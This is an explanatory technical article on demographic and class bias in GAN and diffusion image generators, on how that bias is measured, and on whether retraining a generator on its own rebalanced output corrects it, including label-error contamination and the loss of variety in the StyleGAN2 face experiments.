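# Retraining image generators on their own rebalanced output to correct bias

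## What does it mean for an image generator to be biased?

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Most are either generative adversarial networks (GANs) or diffusion models, which power most current systems that draw a picture from a written description. A trained generator seldom produces every kind of picture equally often. One that draws faces may produce seventeen white faces for each Black one. Another, trained on equal numbers of frogs and dogs, may still produce three frogs for every dog. In one proposed remedy, developers generate many images with the skewed generator, keep a set in the proportions they want, and train the same model or a new one on that set. Judging this remedy requires some understanding of where the skew comes from and how to measure it.

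### GANs and diffusion models

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The first, the generator in the narrow sense, turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The space of all such vectors is the latent space. The second, the discriminator, scores how likely an image is to come from the training collection. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator so that its scores separate real images from generated ones and adjusting the generator so that its images score higher. After training, the discriminator is no longer needed, and each new latent vector produces a new image. Much of the research on faces uses StyleGAN2, a GAN from the chip maker NVIDIA.

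*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) describes how a diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, random noise of strength σ is added to clean images, and a network D learns to guess the clean image from the noisy one. For a noisy image x, (D(x, σ) − x)/σ² points towards more probable images. Generation starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in that direction while lowering σ, until a clean image remains. The sampler is the procedure that sets the number and size of the steps and whether to mix in fresh noise between them. A user can swap it without changing the trained network. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also take a text prompt, which an encoder turns into numbers that steer every step.

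Both families learn a distribution. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the training images come from an unknown probability distribution, and describes training as a search for parameters that bring the model's own distribution close to it. Matching that distribution includes matching its proportions. The total probability a model gives to images that show a horse is the fraction of its images that show one, which is its group share for horses. If 4% of the training faces are Black, a generator that matched its data perfectly would draw 4% Black faces, and it would have made no mistake by the standard of its training objective.

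### Bias from the data and bias from the model

Representation bias is the gap between the group shares a generator produces and the shares wanted of it, which together make up the target distribution. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, write it for a single attribute as a subtraction: the attribute's share in the output minus its share in an ideal reference distribution. Putting the training data in between splits the gap into two parts:

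generated share − target share = (training share − target share) + (generated share − training share)

The first bracket is the bias inherited from the data, and the second is the bias the model adds. The target does not appear in the second bracket, so people who disagree about the right proportions can still agree on how much bias a model has added, though not on the total. For example, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compares generated faces with the world's population, which is about 17% Black by the paper's accounting. A generator whose faces were exactly 17% Black would be unbiased relative to that target, but well short of the 25% needed for an equal split among the paper's four racial categories.

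The standard illustration of inherited bias is Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 high-resolution face photographs collected from the photo site Flickr. FFHQ has no race labels, so Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, drew 1,000 of its images at random and asked paid annotators what race they perceived. The annotators perceived 69% of the faces as white, 4% as Black and 27% as neither. These figures are rough, since the same procedure agreed with existing labels 76% of the time on a different face dataset, though annotators confused Black and white faces least. StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ reproduces the skew. When Jain, Memon and Togelius (2023), in *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions*, sampled 10,000 faces from it, an automatic classifier counted more than 5,000 as white and fewer than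 500 as Black and Indian combined.

Text-to-image models show skews of similar size. Wei and colleagues asked eight of them, released between 2023 and 2025, for a photorealistic portrait of a person and collected 1,000 faces from each. In three models, more than 80% of the faces were white, while white people make up about 11% of the world's population. In six, people aged 20 to 39 made up over 80% of the faces. Counting one attribute at a time hides some gaps. Women made up 36% of the faces from the model FLUX and Black people 8.8%, but young Black women made up only 1.9%, compared with the 5.3% that Wei and colleagues estimate for the world. It is hard to tell which category these models' bias belongs in, because their training sets contain billions of images without demographic labels.

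*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Across 103 models released from August 2022 to December 2024, general-purpose ones became steadily less biased. But the survey used prompts for everyday objects and measured things such as unrequested objects in the picture, so a model could improve on these measures and still draw mostly white faces.

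### How much a model adds

Maluleke and colleagues tested whether GANs worsen racial imbalance in their training data. They trained a variant of StyleGAN2 on sets of 12,000 faces with Black and white people in ratios of 80 to 20, 50 to 50 and 20 to 80. In all three cases, the training ratio fell inside the 95% confidence interval around the generated ratio, so the model added no imbalance beyond sampling error. The same held for the FFHQ dataset.

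The generator added considerable bias when used with truncation, a common setting that pulls each latent vector towards the average one. Truncation reduces variety to improve quality, and annotators rated truncated faces as more realistic. At a truncation level of 0.5, the share of Black faces from the FFHQ model fell from 4% to 0%. Truncation favoured whichever group was in the majority, so the model trained on 80% Black faces still produced mostly Black faces. If the target is one third for each of the three categories, the FFHQ data account for 29 percentage points of the shortfall in Black faces, and truncation accounts for the other 4, which were all the Black faces the model had still been producing.

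Zhang and colleagues looked for added bias without any such setting. They trained diffusion models and a GAN called BigGAN on photographs of celebrities and of clothes, used the same classifier to label held-out real images and 10,000 generated ones, and compared the share of images with each attribute. For attributes that are clearly present or absent, such as eyeglasses, the large diffusion model's shares differed from the real ones by an average of 0.71 percentage points for the celebrities and 0.98 for the clothes. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, such as "young" or "smiling", the smallest average shifts were 3.25 and 4.73 points. The classifier may account for part of that larger figure, because many images fall near its dividing line on such attributes, so a slight change in the pictures flips many labels. BigGAN shifted more than the large diffusion model.

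If a model's training set is balanced, any skew in its output must come from the model. The CIFAR-10 dataset has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten equally large classes of animals and vehicles. Khilar sampled 10,000 images from EDM, a diffusion model that NVIDIA trained on CIFAR-10, and labelled them with a classifier that is right 98.4% of the time. On average, a class was off its proper frequency by about 9.5%, compared with the 2.4% expected from chance alone. For a class that should hold a tenth of the images, that is about one percentage point, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues found for clear-cut attributes. Horses and automobiles came up too often, birds and deer too rarely. An older diffusion model, DDPM, was far more skewed, with frogs making up 19% of its images and dogs and ships about 6% each. To imitate skewed training data, researchers also cut CIFAR-10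 down to a "long-tailed" version, in which some classes have many more images than others. The one that Jain and colleagues use keeps 20,431 of the 50,000 training images, with ten times as many in the largest class as in the smallest.

Some of this belongs to the sampler. With a coarse sampler of 256 noisy steps, the same EDM network had an imbalance of 17%, against 9.5% under its default sampler, though half-precision runs of the coarse sampler gave only 12–15%. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, made the sampler their whole subject, holding trained diffusion models fixed and varying the settings. One of these is guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the prompt or class label. At each step the model computes one direction with the label and one without, and the sampler follows

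direction with label + w × (direction with label − direction without label)

where w sets the strength. On digits with colour-coded backgrounds and on a subset of FFHQ in which most young faces are women and most old faces are men, a high w pushed the stereotyped combinations above their share in the training data. A low w with few steps brought them below it. In Stable Diffusion, prompted for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. That looks like a small change until one counts the women, whose share fell by about three quarters.

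Here more steps meant more bias, while in Khilar's experiment the coarser sampler was the more skewed one. The models, samplers and definitions of bias differ, so the two results don't establish a general rule about step counts. But they do show that a group's share of the output depends on the sampler settings as well as the network, so comparing two models means little unless those settings match. Text prompts also complicate comparisons. Roos and colleagues recount earlier work in which Stable Diffusion seemed to amplify the gender stereotypes in its training data. Much of the apparent amplification came from comparing images made with short, gender-neutral prompts against training images with long, detailed captions, but some remained after the researchers allowed for this mismatch.

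### Putting numbers on it

Two measures compare each group's share of the generated images with a target share. Choi and colleagues introduced the fairness discrepancy, which is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of shares (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). It is 0 when the shares match exactly. Generated images come without labels, so a separate model, the auxiliary classifier, assigns each one to a group, and its mistakes affect the result. Choi and colleagues took their target shares from a reference dataset, while Jain and colleagues avoided needing one by setting an equal target share for every group.

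The disparate impact ratio divides one group's share of the generated images by the share of the group that the model favours, so 1 means parity. Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, apply it to image generators with the "80% rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of a biased model. That threshold comes from US employment guidelines, which use it to compare the rates at which an employer selects applicants from different groups (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that those guidelines are unconstitutional, and for images the threshold was only ever a borrowed convention. A generator has no applicants, so the ratio uses shares instead of selection rates, which makes sense only if the target is equal shares.

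Suppose a generator draws 90% men and 10% women, and the target is 50/50. The discrepancy is √[(0.9 − 0.5)² + (0.1 − 0.5)²] = √0.32 ≈ 0.566. The ratio is 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11. The table compares this example with the shares that Esposito and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts that mentioned neither gender nor ethnicity.

| Shares of two groups, target 50/50 | Fairness discrepancy | Disparate impact ratio |
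|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.566 | 0.11 |
| 69% men and 31% women (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 0.269 | 0.45 |
| 55.6% and 44.4% (the edge of the 80% rule) | 0.079 | 0.80 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 1 |

Discrepancies are comparable only between tests with the same number of groups. When the target gives every group an equal share, the worst possible value is 0.71 for two groups, 0.91 for six and 0.95 for ten. The 0.4525 that Jain and colleagues report for StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, over six racial groups, is about half of the worst case. The measure also changes little when a generator drops a small group. If the target gives a group 4% and the generator gives that whole share to one other group, the discrepancy is 0.057, even though the dropped group's ratio falls to zero.

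Other measures concern the images themselves. The most common is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It passes generated and reference images through Inception, a network built for classifying images, and records 2,048 numbers, or features, for each. It then summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. FID runs high on small samples, so two values need the same number of images behind them. It also depends on the mix of groups in the reference set, so a corrected generator can score worse against skewed reference photographs because its proportions have changed.

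FID combines the quality and variety of generated images in a single score, while precision and recall measure the two separately. Precision and recall both rely on estimating the region of feature space that a set of images occupies, usually by drawing a ball around each image, large enough to reach one of its nearest neighbours. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall inside the region of the reference images, and recall is the fraction of reference images that fall inside the region of the generated ones. Jain and colleagues report a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.43 for StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, which means that most of its faces resemble real ones, but they cover less than half of the variety in the photographs.

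No single number is enough to measure a generator's bias. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, BigGAN had larger shifts in group shares than the large diffusion model, although their overall image scores were similar. A generator that drew one Black face and one white face over and over would have a discrepancy of 0, so within-group diversity, or how varied the images of a single group are, must be measured separately.

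### The remedy and the worry

Jain and colleagues observe that a skewed generator can still draw the groups it under-produces. They search its output for images of each group, assemble a synthetic dataset with equal numbers of each, and train a generator of the same design on it. The method needs an auxiliary classifier but none of the original photographs, which may be private or no longer available.

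One risk is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models over repeated rounds lose rare content, variety or quality. Jain and colleagues retrain only once and expect this to keep the risk small. But diffusion models generate common kinds of image well and rare kinds less well, according to *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026), and a balanced set has to rely most heavily on the rare kinds.

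## How can a biased model supply balanced training data?

The case for using a skewed generator as a source of balanced data rests on separating how often it draws a group from what it draws when it does. Let p(d) be the share of group d in the output, and p(x|d) the probability of a particular image x among the images of that group. The generator's whole distribution is then

p(x) = Σ p(d) p(x|d)

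where the sum runs over all groups. Rebalancing replaces each p(d) with a target share t(d) and leaves p(x|d) alone:

q(x) = Σ t(d) p(x|d)

Suppose a group makes up 4% of the output and the target is 50%. Every image of that group becomes 12.5 times as likely as before (0.5/0.04), and every other image about half as likely (0.5/0.96). Relative likelihoods within the group don't change, so an image that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely.

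Jain and colleagues make this argument for GANs. The developer chooses each group's share of the synthetic dataset, so the shares are correct by construction. The generator's images of each group then only need to follow the same distribution as that group's images in an ideal balanced dataset. Jain and colleagues expect this to be roughly true because GANs produce highly realistic images. That is a weak reason, since the images of a group can all look realistic while missing much of the group's variety.

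The formula also shows that rebalancing can't add information about a group that the generator lacked, because every image in the new dataset is one the old generator could already produce. The auxiliary classifier adds outside knowledge only about which images belong to which group. FFHQ contains roughly 2,800 Black faces, and 50,000 synthetic ones are recombinations of what the model learned from those photographs. Recombination can still produce many distinct faces. Jain, Memon and Togelius (2023), in *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2*, generated 50,000 faces for each of six racial groups, and a face-recognition model matched very few pairs of them as the same person.

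Retraining on such a dataset can therefore correct a model under four conditions:

- The generator covers the group, producing it at least occasionally.
- Its images of the group are faithful, meaning both realistic and as varied as the real group.
- The labels used to select the images are accurate.
- The student, which is the model trained on the balanced set, reproduces the proportions it is shown.

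### How well generators draw rare groups

A model covers a group d if p(d), its probability of generating that group, is above zero. *RAIGen* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires a minority attribute to have a positive probability of appearing in a text-to-image model's output. It excludes attributes with zero probability because the model doesn't represent them, and reweighting can't help with those. In practice, it is hard to tell an absent group from a very rare one. If 10,000 images contain no example of a group, its true share could still be as high as about 0.03%. Sampler settings also affect coverage. A developer who increases truncation to get cleaner training images may remove the group they are looking for, as happened with Black faces in StyleGAN2.

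Faithfulness is the harder condition, and generated images of rare groups tend not to meet it. *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that diffusion models trained on imbalanced classes lost much of their variety in the rare ones. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (Chen, Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested a standard diffusion model on a long-tailed version of the TinyImageNet dataset, in which the most common third of the classes held about 80% of the training images and the rarest third about 3%. The model scored an FID (lower is better) of 21.3 on the common classes and 40.1 on the rare ones, and its images of each rare class clustered around the few training examples. The same kind of model trained on the full, balanced dataset scored 25.6 on those rare classes, so they are not especially hard to draw.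 The gap was much smaller on a dataset of places, at 19.3 against 23.7.

These models take a class label as input, so generating a thousand images of a rare class takes no more computation than generating a thousand of a common one. The only obstacle to a balanced training set is the quality of the images.

Part of the trouble seems to come from the imbalance itself, as well as from the small number of examples. *CORAL* (Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues, 2025) trained a diffusion model on a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 airplanes and only 50 trucks. In the network's narrow middle layer, the representations of rare classes overlapped heavily with those of common ones, and such models often give rare classes features from common ones. When every class had equally few images, the overlap was much weaker. The evidence for this cause is less secure than the evidence that quality falls, because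 it consists mainly of two-dimensional maps of a high-dimensional space, which can distort distances.

If Rodriguez and colleagues are right, the formula's separation of p(d) from p(x|d) holds for a finished model but not for its training. The imbalance that made the group rare also made its images worse, and resampling the model's output afterwards corrects only the group's share. Showing a model each group equally often can still help, even without new information. Chen and colleagues lowered the rare-class FID from 40.1 to 33.6 just by resampling the training images so that rare classes came up more often. A student model trained on a balanced synthetic set also sees each group equally often, but it learns from the first model's flawed images instead of real photographs.

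### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to collect the images is to generate them at random, label each one with the auxiliary classifier, and keep those from groups that don't yet have enough. If the classifier makes no mistakes, this rejection sampling leaves p(x|d) unchanged, because it accepts images within each group in the same proportions as the generator produces them.

Getting balanced data from a biased model means discarding many images. If group d makes up a share p(d) of the model's output, finding one image of that group takes 1/p(d) draws on average, or 25 draws for a 4% group. Collecting 50,000 such images takes about 1.25 million draws. The other 1.2 million images show the majority, and a two-group dataset needs only 50,000 of them. The rarest group determines how many images the model must generate, and combinations of attributes are rarer than single attributes. Young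 Black women made up 1.9% of the faces from FLUX, so each image of one would take about 53 draws.

The numbers are worse for StyleGAN2. Jain and colleagues used a classifier on 10,000 random faces, and it labeled more than 6,500 as white, 171 as Black and 26 as Indian. At those rates, 50,000 Black faces would take 2.9 million draws and 50,000 Indian faces 19 million. Jain and colleagues also measured how long it took to collect 1,000 faces of each group by rejection sampling and by searching the latent space.

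| Group | Rejection sampling (minutes) | Latent search (minutes) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 844 | 17 | 49 times |
| Indian | 752 | 31 | 24 times |
| White | 21 | 14 | 1.5 times |

The timings agree with the count of Black faces but not with the count of Indian faces, which should have taken several times longer to collect than Black faces. The timing for white faces implies a speed of about 75 draws a minute, so 1.25 million draws would take about 12 days. Ten machines would finish in little more than a day because the draws are independent. Whether rejection sampling is feasible at scale therefore depends on the budget, although Jain and colleagues call it implausible.

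### Searching the latent space

Latent search is faster because nearby latent vectors usually produce similar images. Once random sampling has found one face from the wanted group, its neighbours are likely to belong to the group too. Jain and colleagues use an evolutionary search that spreads outwards from that face and continues only where the classifier still assigns the images to the wanted group.

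However, the method no longer samples from p(x|d). The images depend on where each search starts, how large its steps are and when it stops. In one of StyleGAN2's two latent spaces, long searches from a single starting point began to produce variants of the same person, which Jain and colleagues avoid by limiting the length of each search. A group can therefore have exactly the right share of the data but be less diverse than a random sample from p(x|d).

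*Quality-Diversity Generative Sampling for Learning with Synthetic Data* (Chang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) tries to control that diversity directly. It uses a quality-diversity algorithm, which looks for a good solution in every part of a space of traits, rather than the single best solution that ordinary optimisation looks for. For StyleGAN2 faces, the paper uses four traits: masculine or feminine appearance, light or dark skin, short or long hair, and an age in the twenties or the fifties. It measures each trait with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, by subtracting the score for one description from the score for its opposite. Another pair of descriptions, of a detailed photo and of an obscure or fake one, supplies most of the quality score. Penalties discourage images too similar to recent ones and latent vectors too far from the usual range. The algorithm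 uses the four trait scores to assign each face to a cell in an archive, and keeps the best face it has found for each cell.

The search starts from a latent vector θ. It computes the direction that most increases the quality score f and the direction that most increases each trait score m₁ to m₄. It then creates 32 new vectors of the form

θ′ = θ + |c₀|∇f + c₁∇m₁ + c₂∇m₂ + c₃∇m₃ + c₄∇m₄

with random coefficients c. Because of the absolute value, every branch heads towards higher quality. The trait coefficients can take either sign, so one branch may lead to darker skin and longer hair and another to the reverse. Faces that improve the archive go into it, θ moves towards the branches that improved it most, and the distribution of the coefficients shifts in their favour. If nothing improves, the search restarts from a random face in the archive.

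A run of 6,000 such steps produced 15,000 faces in about four hours on one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. Three runs produced 50,000 faces in about 17.5 hours. Each run generated about 198,000 images, or 13 for every one kept.

In the resulting set, a separate classifier labelled 25.2% of faces as dark-skinned, up from 9.4% under random sampling, and 45.7% as old, up from 37.0%. Light-skinned faces still outnumbered dark-skinned ones by more than two to one. Spreading images evenly over CLIP's scores doesn't give equal group shares, so a developer with an exact target would have to select again from the archive. Some combinations, such as dark skin with a feminine appearance, remained sparse. Traits outside the four also changed, with the share of faces looking straight at the camera rising from 54.5% to 68.0%.

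Chang and colleagues used the synthetic faces to pretrain face-recognition models and did not retrain the generator. When the real training photographs were skewed, pretraining on the balanced faces raised accuracy on dark-skinned faces from 88.08% to 88.94%. But pretraining on 50,000 randomly sampled faces raised it to 88.69%, so most of the gain came from adding synthetic faces rather than balancing them. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the search fails if the generator cannot draw the wanted concept well enough.

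### Naming the group in the prompt

With a text-to-image model, a developer can prompt for an underrepresented group directly, for instance by filling a template with different ethnicities. If the model follows the prompt, nearly every image is usable, even if the group rarely appears unprompted. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues found that small additions to a prompt could bring out attributes that a model otherwise seldom produces. Only suppressing the dominant attribute was less useful, because it raised the probability of the minority groups unevenly.

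Prompting for a group can also change how the model depicts it. The Black women a model draws when asked for "a Black woman" may differ from those it draws when asked for "a person", and they may be more stereotyped. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) gave Stable Diffusion near-synonyms such as "a person" and "one person" and got markedly different proportions of men and women. Chang and colleagues noticed similar side effects when they used text to steer StyleGAN2. Asking for a "well-lit" photo made skin lighter, and asking for "young" and "old" people produced many children and elderly people. Prompting therefore reduces the number of images the model has to generate, but the images still need to be checked.

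GANs can take a class label instead of a prompt. Teo and colleagues point out that training such a GAN requires a large labelled dataset, and that its images don't always match the labels.

### How label errors contaminate a balanced set

Most of a skewed generator's images belong to the majority group. If the classifier that sorts them mislabels a small share of these majority images, they can make up much of the minority set.

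Suppose 4% of a generator's images show the minority, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of those but also labels 2% of the other images as minority. Out of 10,000 images, 400 show the minority, and the classifier labels 380 of them correctly. It also mislabels 192 of the other 9,600. The "minority" set then has 572 images, of which only 66% are correct. The "majority" set is almost pure, with 20 minority images among 9,428. If a dataset takes equal numbers from the two sets, only 33% of its images show the minority. Yet the classifier labels 97.9% of the original 10,000 images correctly, and using it to check the finished dataset would give a 50/50 split.

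In general, if p is the group's true share, a the fraction of the group that the classifier catches and b the fraction of everyone else that it admits, then

labelled share = pa + (1 − p)b

fraction of the set that is correct = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

Teo and colleagues derive the first of these as part of a statistical model of classifier error. The second shows why rarity matters so much. As p shrinks, the number of true members falls while the number of false ones hardly changes. The results below all use the same classifier.

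| True share of the group in the output | Correct images in the "minority" set | True minority share after 50/50 balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 51% |
| 20% | 92% | 47% |
| 10% | 84% | 42% |
| 4% | 66% | 33% |
| 1% | 32% | 16% |

A catch rate of 95% is realistic for some attributes. The documentation of DeepFace, the open-source library whose classifier Jain and colleagues used, lists 97.44% accuracy for gender and a catch rate (recall) of 95.05%. Race is much harder to classify. *Race and Ethnicity Prediction in Keras*, a tutorial on how the library's six-group race model was built, reports 68% accuracy on test photographs. If the errors were spread evenly over the five wrong labels and a group made up 4% of the images, only about 31% of the images labeled as that group would be correct. The errors probably aren't spread evenly, and generated portraits may be easier to label than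 everyday photographs, so the 31% figure is a rough illustration of the risk, not an estimate for any actual dataset.

Jain and colleagues assume a perfect classifier but also discuss what happens when it makes mistakes. They expect few errors from latent search, because a search that starts from a mislabelled face soon reaches neighbours that the classifier labels correctly, and stops. That would hold for isolated mistakes, but if some feature, such as dim lighting, regularly causes the classifier to mislabel faces, neighbouring faces will often share it, and one bad starting point could produce many wrong images. The starting points come from rejection sampling, with the contamination rates given above.

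A developer can reduce contamination by accepting only images that the classifier labels with high confidence. If a stricter threshold accepted 70% of the 4% group's images and 0.2% of everyone else's, about 94% of the accepted images would be correctly labeled, but each would take about 33 draws instead of 17. The bigger drawback may be reduced diversity, since the rejected 30% would tend to show the group's less typical members, and the student would never train on them.

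### Whether the student keeps the proportions

A perfectly balanced training set doesn't guarantee balanced output. DDPM, for example, generated too many frogs after training on CIFAR-10. Jain and colleagues warn that GANs can also become unbalanced by favouring the kinds of image that are hard for the discriminator to classify as real or fake. When they trained StyleGAN2 from scratch on balanced synthetic faces, its fairness discrepancy was 0.099, which over six groups is a typical error of about 4 percentage points on a target of 16.7%. On CIFAR-10 the discrepancy was only 0.029, or roughly 1 point on a target of 10%. A GAN trained on the real, balanced CIFAR-10 images had the same discrepancy, so the error there probably comes from GAN training in general and not from synthetic images.

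## Does retraining a GAN on its own balanced images work?

Jain and colleagues tested retraining a GAN on its own balanced images, using faces and CIFAR-10. In both cases, the new generator produced groups in nearly equal shares but covered less of the variety in real photographs than the original. The loss of variety was severe on faces.

### From a skewed generator to a balanced dataset

For the face experiment, Jain and colleagues trained their own StyleGAN2 on FFHQ at 256 by 256 pixels, so that they could measure it and its successors in the same way. The latent search needs only the trained generator and an auxiliary classifier, and runs separately for each group:

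1. Draw random latent vectors until the classifier assigns one of the resulting images to the wanted group. That vector, v, is the starting point and goes into a queue.
2. Take a vector from the queue and generate its image. If the classifier assigns the image to another group, drop the vector.
3. Otherwise keep the vector, and make several mutated copies by adding random numbers between −δ and δ to its coordinates.
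4. Put a copy in the queue only if it lies farther from v than its parent does.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty or the search reaches its limit for one starting point.

Step 4 forces the search away from the starting face. The classifier outputs only yes or no, so the search doesn't favour better images or new kinds of face, unlike the quality-diversity search of Chang and colleagues.

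The search produced 50,000 faces for each of six groups: Black, Indian, Asian, white, Latino Hispanic and Middle Eastern. Jain and colleagues then made 45 images of each face by moving its latent vector in directions known to change pose, expression and lighting, for a total of 13.5 million images of only 300,000 synthetic people. They found that searching StyleGAN2's latent space of random input vectors gave better but less varied faces than searching its larger intermediate latent space, where quality was less reliable.

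The CIFAR-10 experiment used a StyleGAN, trained on the dataset's long-tailed version of 20,431 photographs, to generate 50,000 images of each class. The classifier was trained on the same skewed photographs but still averaged 94% accuracy across the classes of the test set. Both experiments ended by training a new GAN of the same design on the balanced images.

### A fairness loss with no gradient

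Because GANs can drift towards some classes even on balanced data, Jain and colleagues added a penalty to the generator's usual training loss:

L = L(StyleGAN) + Σ λ(d) max(0, 1/|D| − s(d))

Here |D| is the number of groups, s(d) is the share of group d in the current batch of generated images, and λ(d) is a weight that is larger for groups the generator under-produces. Counting only shortfalls is enough, because whenever one group exceeds its equal share, at least one other group falls short.

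As printed, the penalty cannot steer the generator, because the algorithm computes s(d) by counting the classifier's top label for each image. Neural networks are trained using gradients, which describe how the loss responds to a tiny change in the network's weights. Such a change alters each image only slightly, which almost never changes its top label, so the count stays the same and the penalty's gradient is zero. The code behind the results may use a smoother calculation.

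The penalty seems to have had little effect. When it was added to training on the real FFHQ photographs, the fairness discrepancy fell from 0.4525 to 0.4503, a change smaller than the margin of about 0.006 on each figure. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, the discrepancy fell from 0.2279 to 0.2183, which is more than the margin but only a 4% improvement. The margins come from drawing five sets of 10,000 images, so they don't include variation between training runs of the same model.

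A penalty of this kind can work if gradients pass through it. Rangwani, Mopuri and Babu, in *Class Balancing GAN with a Classifier in the Loop*, average the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its labels. An image that the classifier rates as 60% frog and 40% cat adds 0.6 to one class and 0.4 to the other, and a slight change to the image shifts both numbers. Their penalty is

Σ p(k) log p(k) / N(k)

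where p(k) is the average probability of class k in the batch and N(k) is a running estimate of how often the generator has recently produced it. Dividing by N(k) gives the most weight to classes that have become rare. On CIFAR-10 with the same ten-to-one imbalance, a measure of distance from equal shares (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match) fell from 0.14 to 0.01, and FID improved slightly, from 32.53 to 30.48. A separate classifier, trained on balanced data, did the counting. Rangwani and colleagues applied their penalty while training on real photographs, which a developer in Jain and colleagues' scenario doesn't have. Nothing obvious prevents its use when retraining on synthetic ones.

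### The results on faces

Using balanced data worked after the penalty alone had failed. All the models below are StyleGAN2, and the last three columns use the skewed FFHQ dataset as their reference.

| Training | Fairness discrepancy | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.4525 | 4.60 | 0.684 | 0.430 |
| Real photographs, with penalty | 0.4503 | 5.55 | 0.713 | 0.387 |
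| Old model fine-tuned on balanced faces, with penalty | 0.1024 | 23.81 | 0.815 | 0.168 |
| The same, with part of the discriminator frozen | 0.1056 | 24.15 | 0.816 | 0.159 |
| New model on balanced faces | 0.0992 | 24.53 | 0.804 | 0.148 |
| New model on balanced faces, with penalty | 0.0947 | 27.17 | 0.825 | 0.101 |

Jain and colleagues recommend the version in the last row, whose discrepancy is just over a fifth of the original's. The root-mean-square gap between the six groups' shares and the 16.7% target fell from about 18.5 percentage points to 3.9, measured with the same classifier that selected the training faces.

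The other columns are harder to reconcile with the paper's claim that image quality did not suffer. FID rose almost sixfold. Precision went up, so more of the generated faces resembled real ones, but recall, the share of the photographs' variety that the generator reproduced, fell from 43% to 10%.

Jain and colleagues base their claim mainly on four scores that need no reference photographs. EQ-Face measures how useful a face would be for face recognition. NIQE and BRISQUE measure how far an image departs from the statistics of natural images, and CLIP-IQA uses the CLIP network to estimate how good a picture looks.

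| Score | Original model | Retrained model | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Face | 0.550 | 0.574 | higher |
| NIQE | 4.91 | 4.77 | lower |
| BRISQUE | 6.97 | 8.16 | lower |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.684 | 0.660 | higher |

After retraining, two of the four scores improved and two got worse. None of the averages moved by more than about a quarter of the typical spread between individual images, which suggests that a single face from the retrained model looks about as good as one from the original. But these scores rate one image at a time, so a generator that produced the same flawless portrait every time would also do very well on all four. The spread of each score also narrowed after retraining, from 0.148 to 0.126 for EQ-Face, which could reflect either a loss of variety or fewer bad images.

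### Is FID the wrong measure?

Jain and colleagues argue that FID is unsuitable here because it responds to the mix of groups as well as to image quality. They split FFHQ, a dataset of real face photographs, by race. The FID between the groups ranged from 12 to 60, even though their pictures come from the same source and are of similar quality. Between two separate sets of white faces, it was 1.76.

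Other research also found that a better FID doesn't always mean better images. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) compared two generators of celebrity faces and found that FID gave a better score to the one with worse images, because the objects the Inception network detected in them occurred in more realistic proportions. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues traced the problem to Inception's training on ImageNet, a photo collection with categories for seat belts and bow ties but none for people. They generated 250,000 faces with a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, then selected 50,000 of them using weights chosen to minimize FID. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, which would normally count as a major advance, but the faces looked no better. The same distance fell by only 4% when measured with features from CLIP, which did not learn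 from ImageNet labels.

The numbers are weaker evidence than the principle. FID comes out too high on small samples, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that the usual estimator's error can grow in proportion to the square of the number of features divided by the number of images. FFHQ has about 17 white faces for every Black one, so part of the difference between 1.76 and 12 to 60 must come from the size of the groups. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few images to compute FID within the smaller groups. They also computed the kernel inception distance, a related measure that is more reliable on small samples, and it too was higher between groups than within them. So race does affect these features, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

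They also report that on CIFAR-10 the fairness penalty alone improved FID from 11.28 to 10.30 by making the classes more balanced. But 11.28 is the score of a baseline that reweights the training images. The plain model scored 11.13, so the penalty improved on it by 0.83. The penalty also hardly changed the class shares, and a difference of 0.83 between two single training runs could have other causes.

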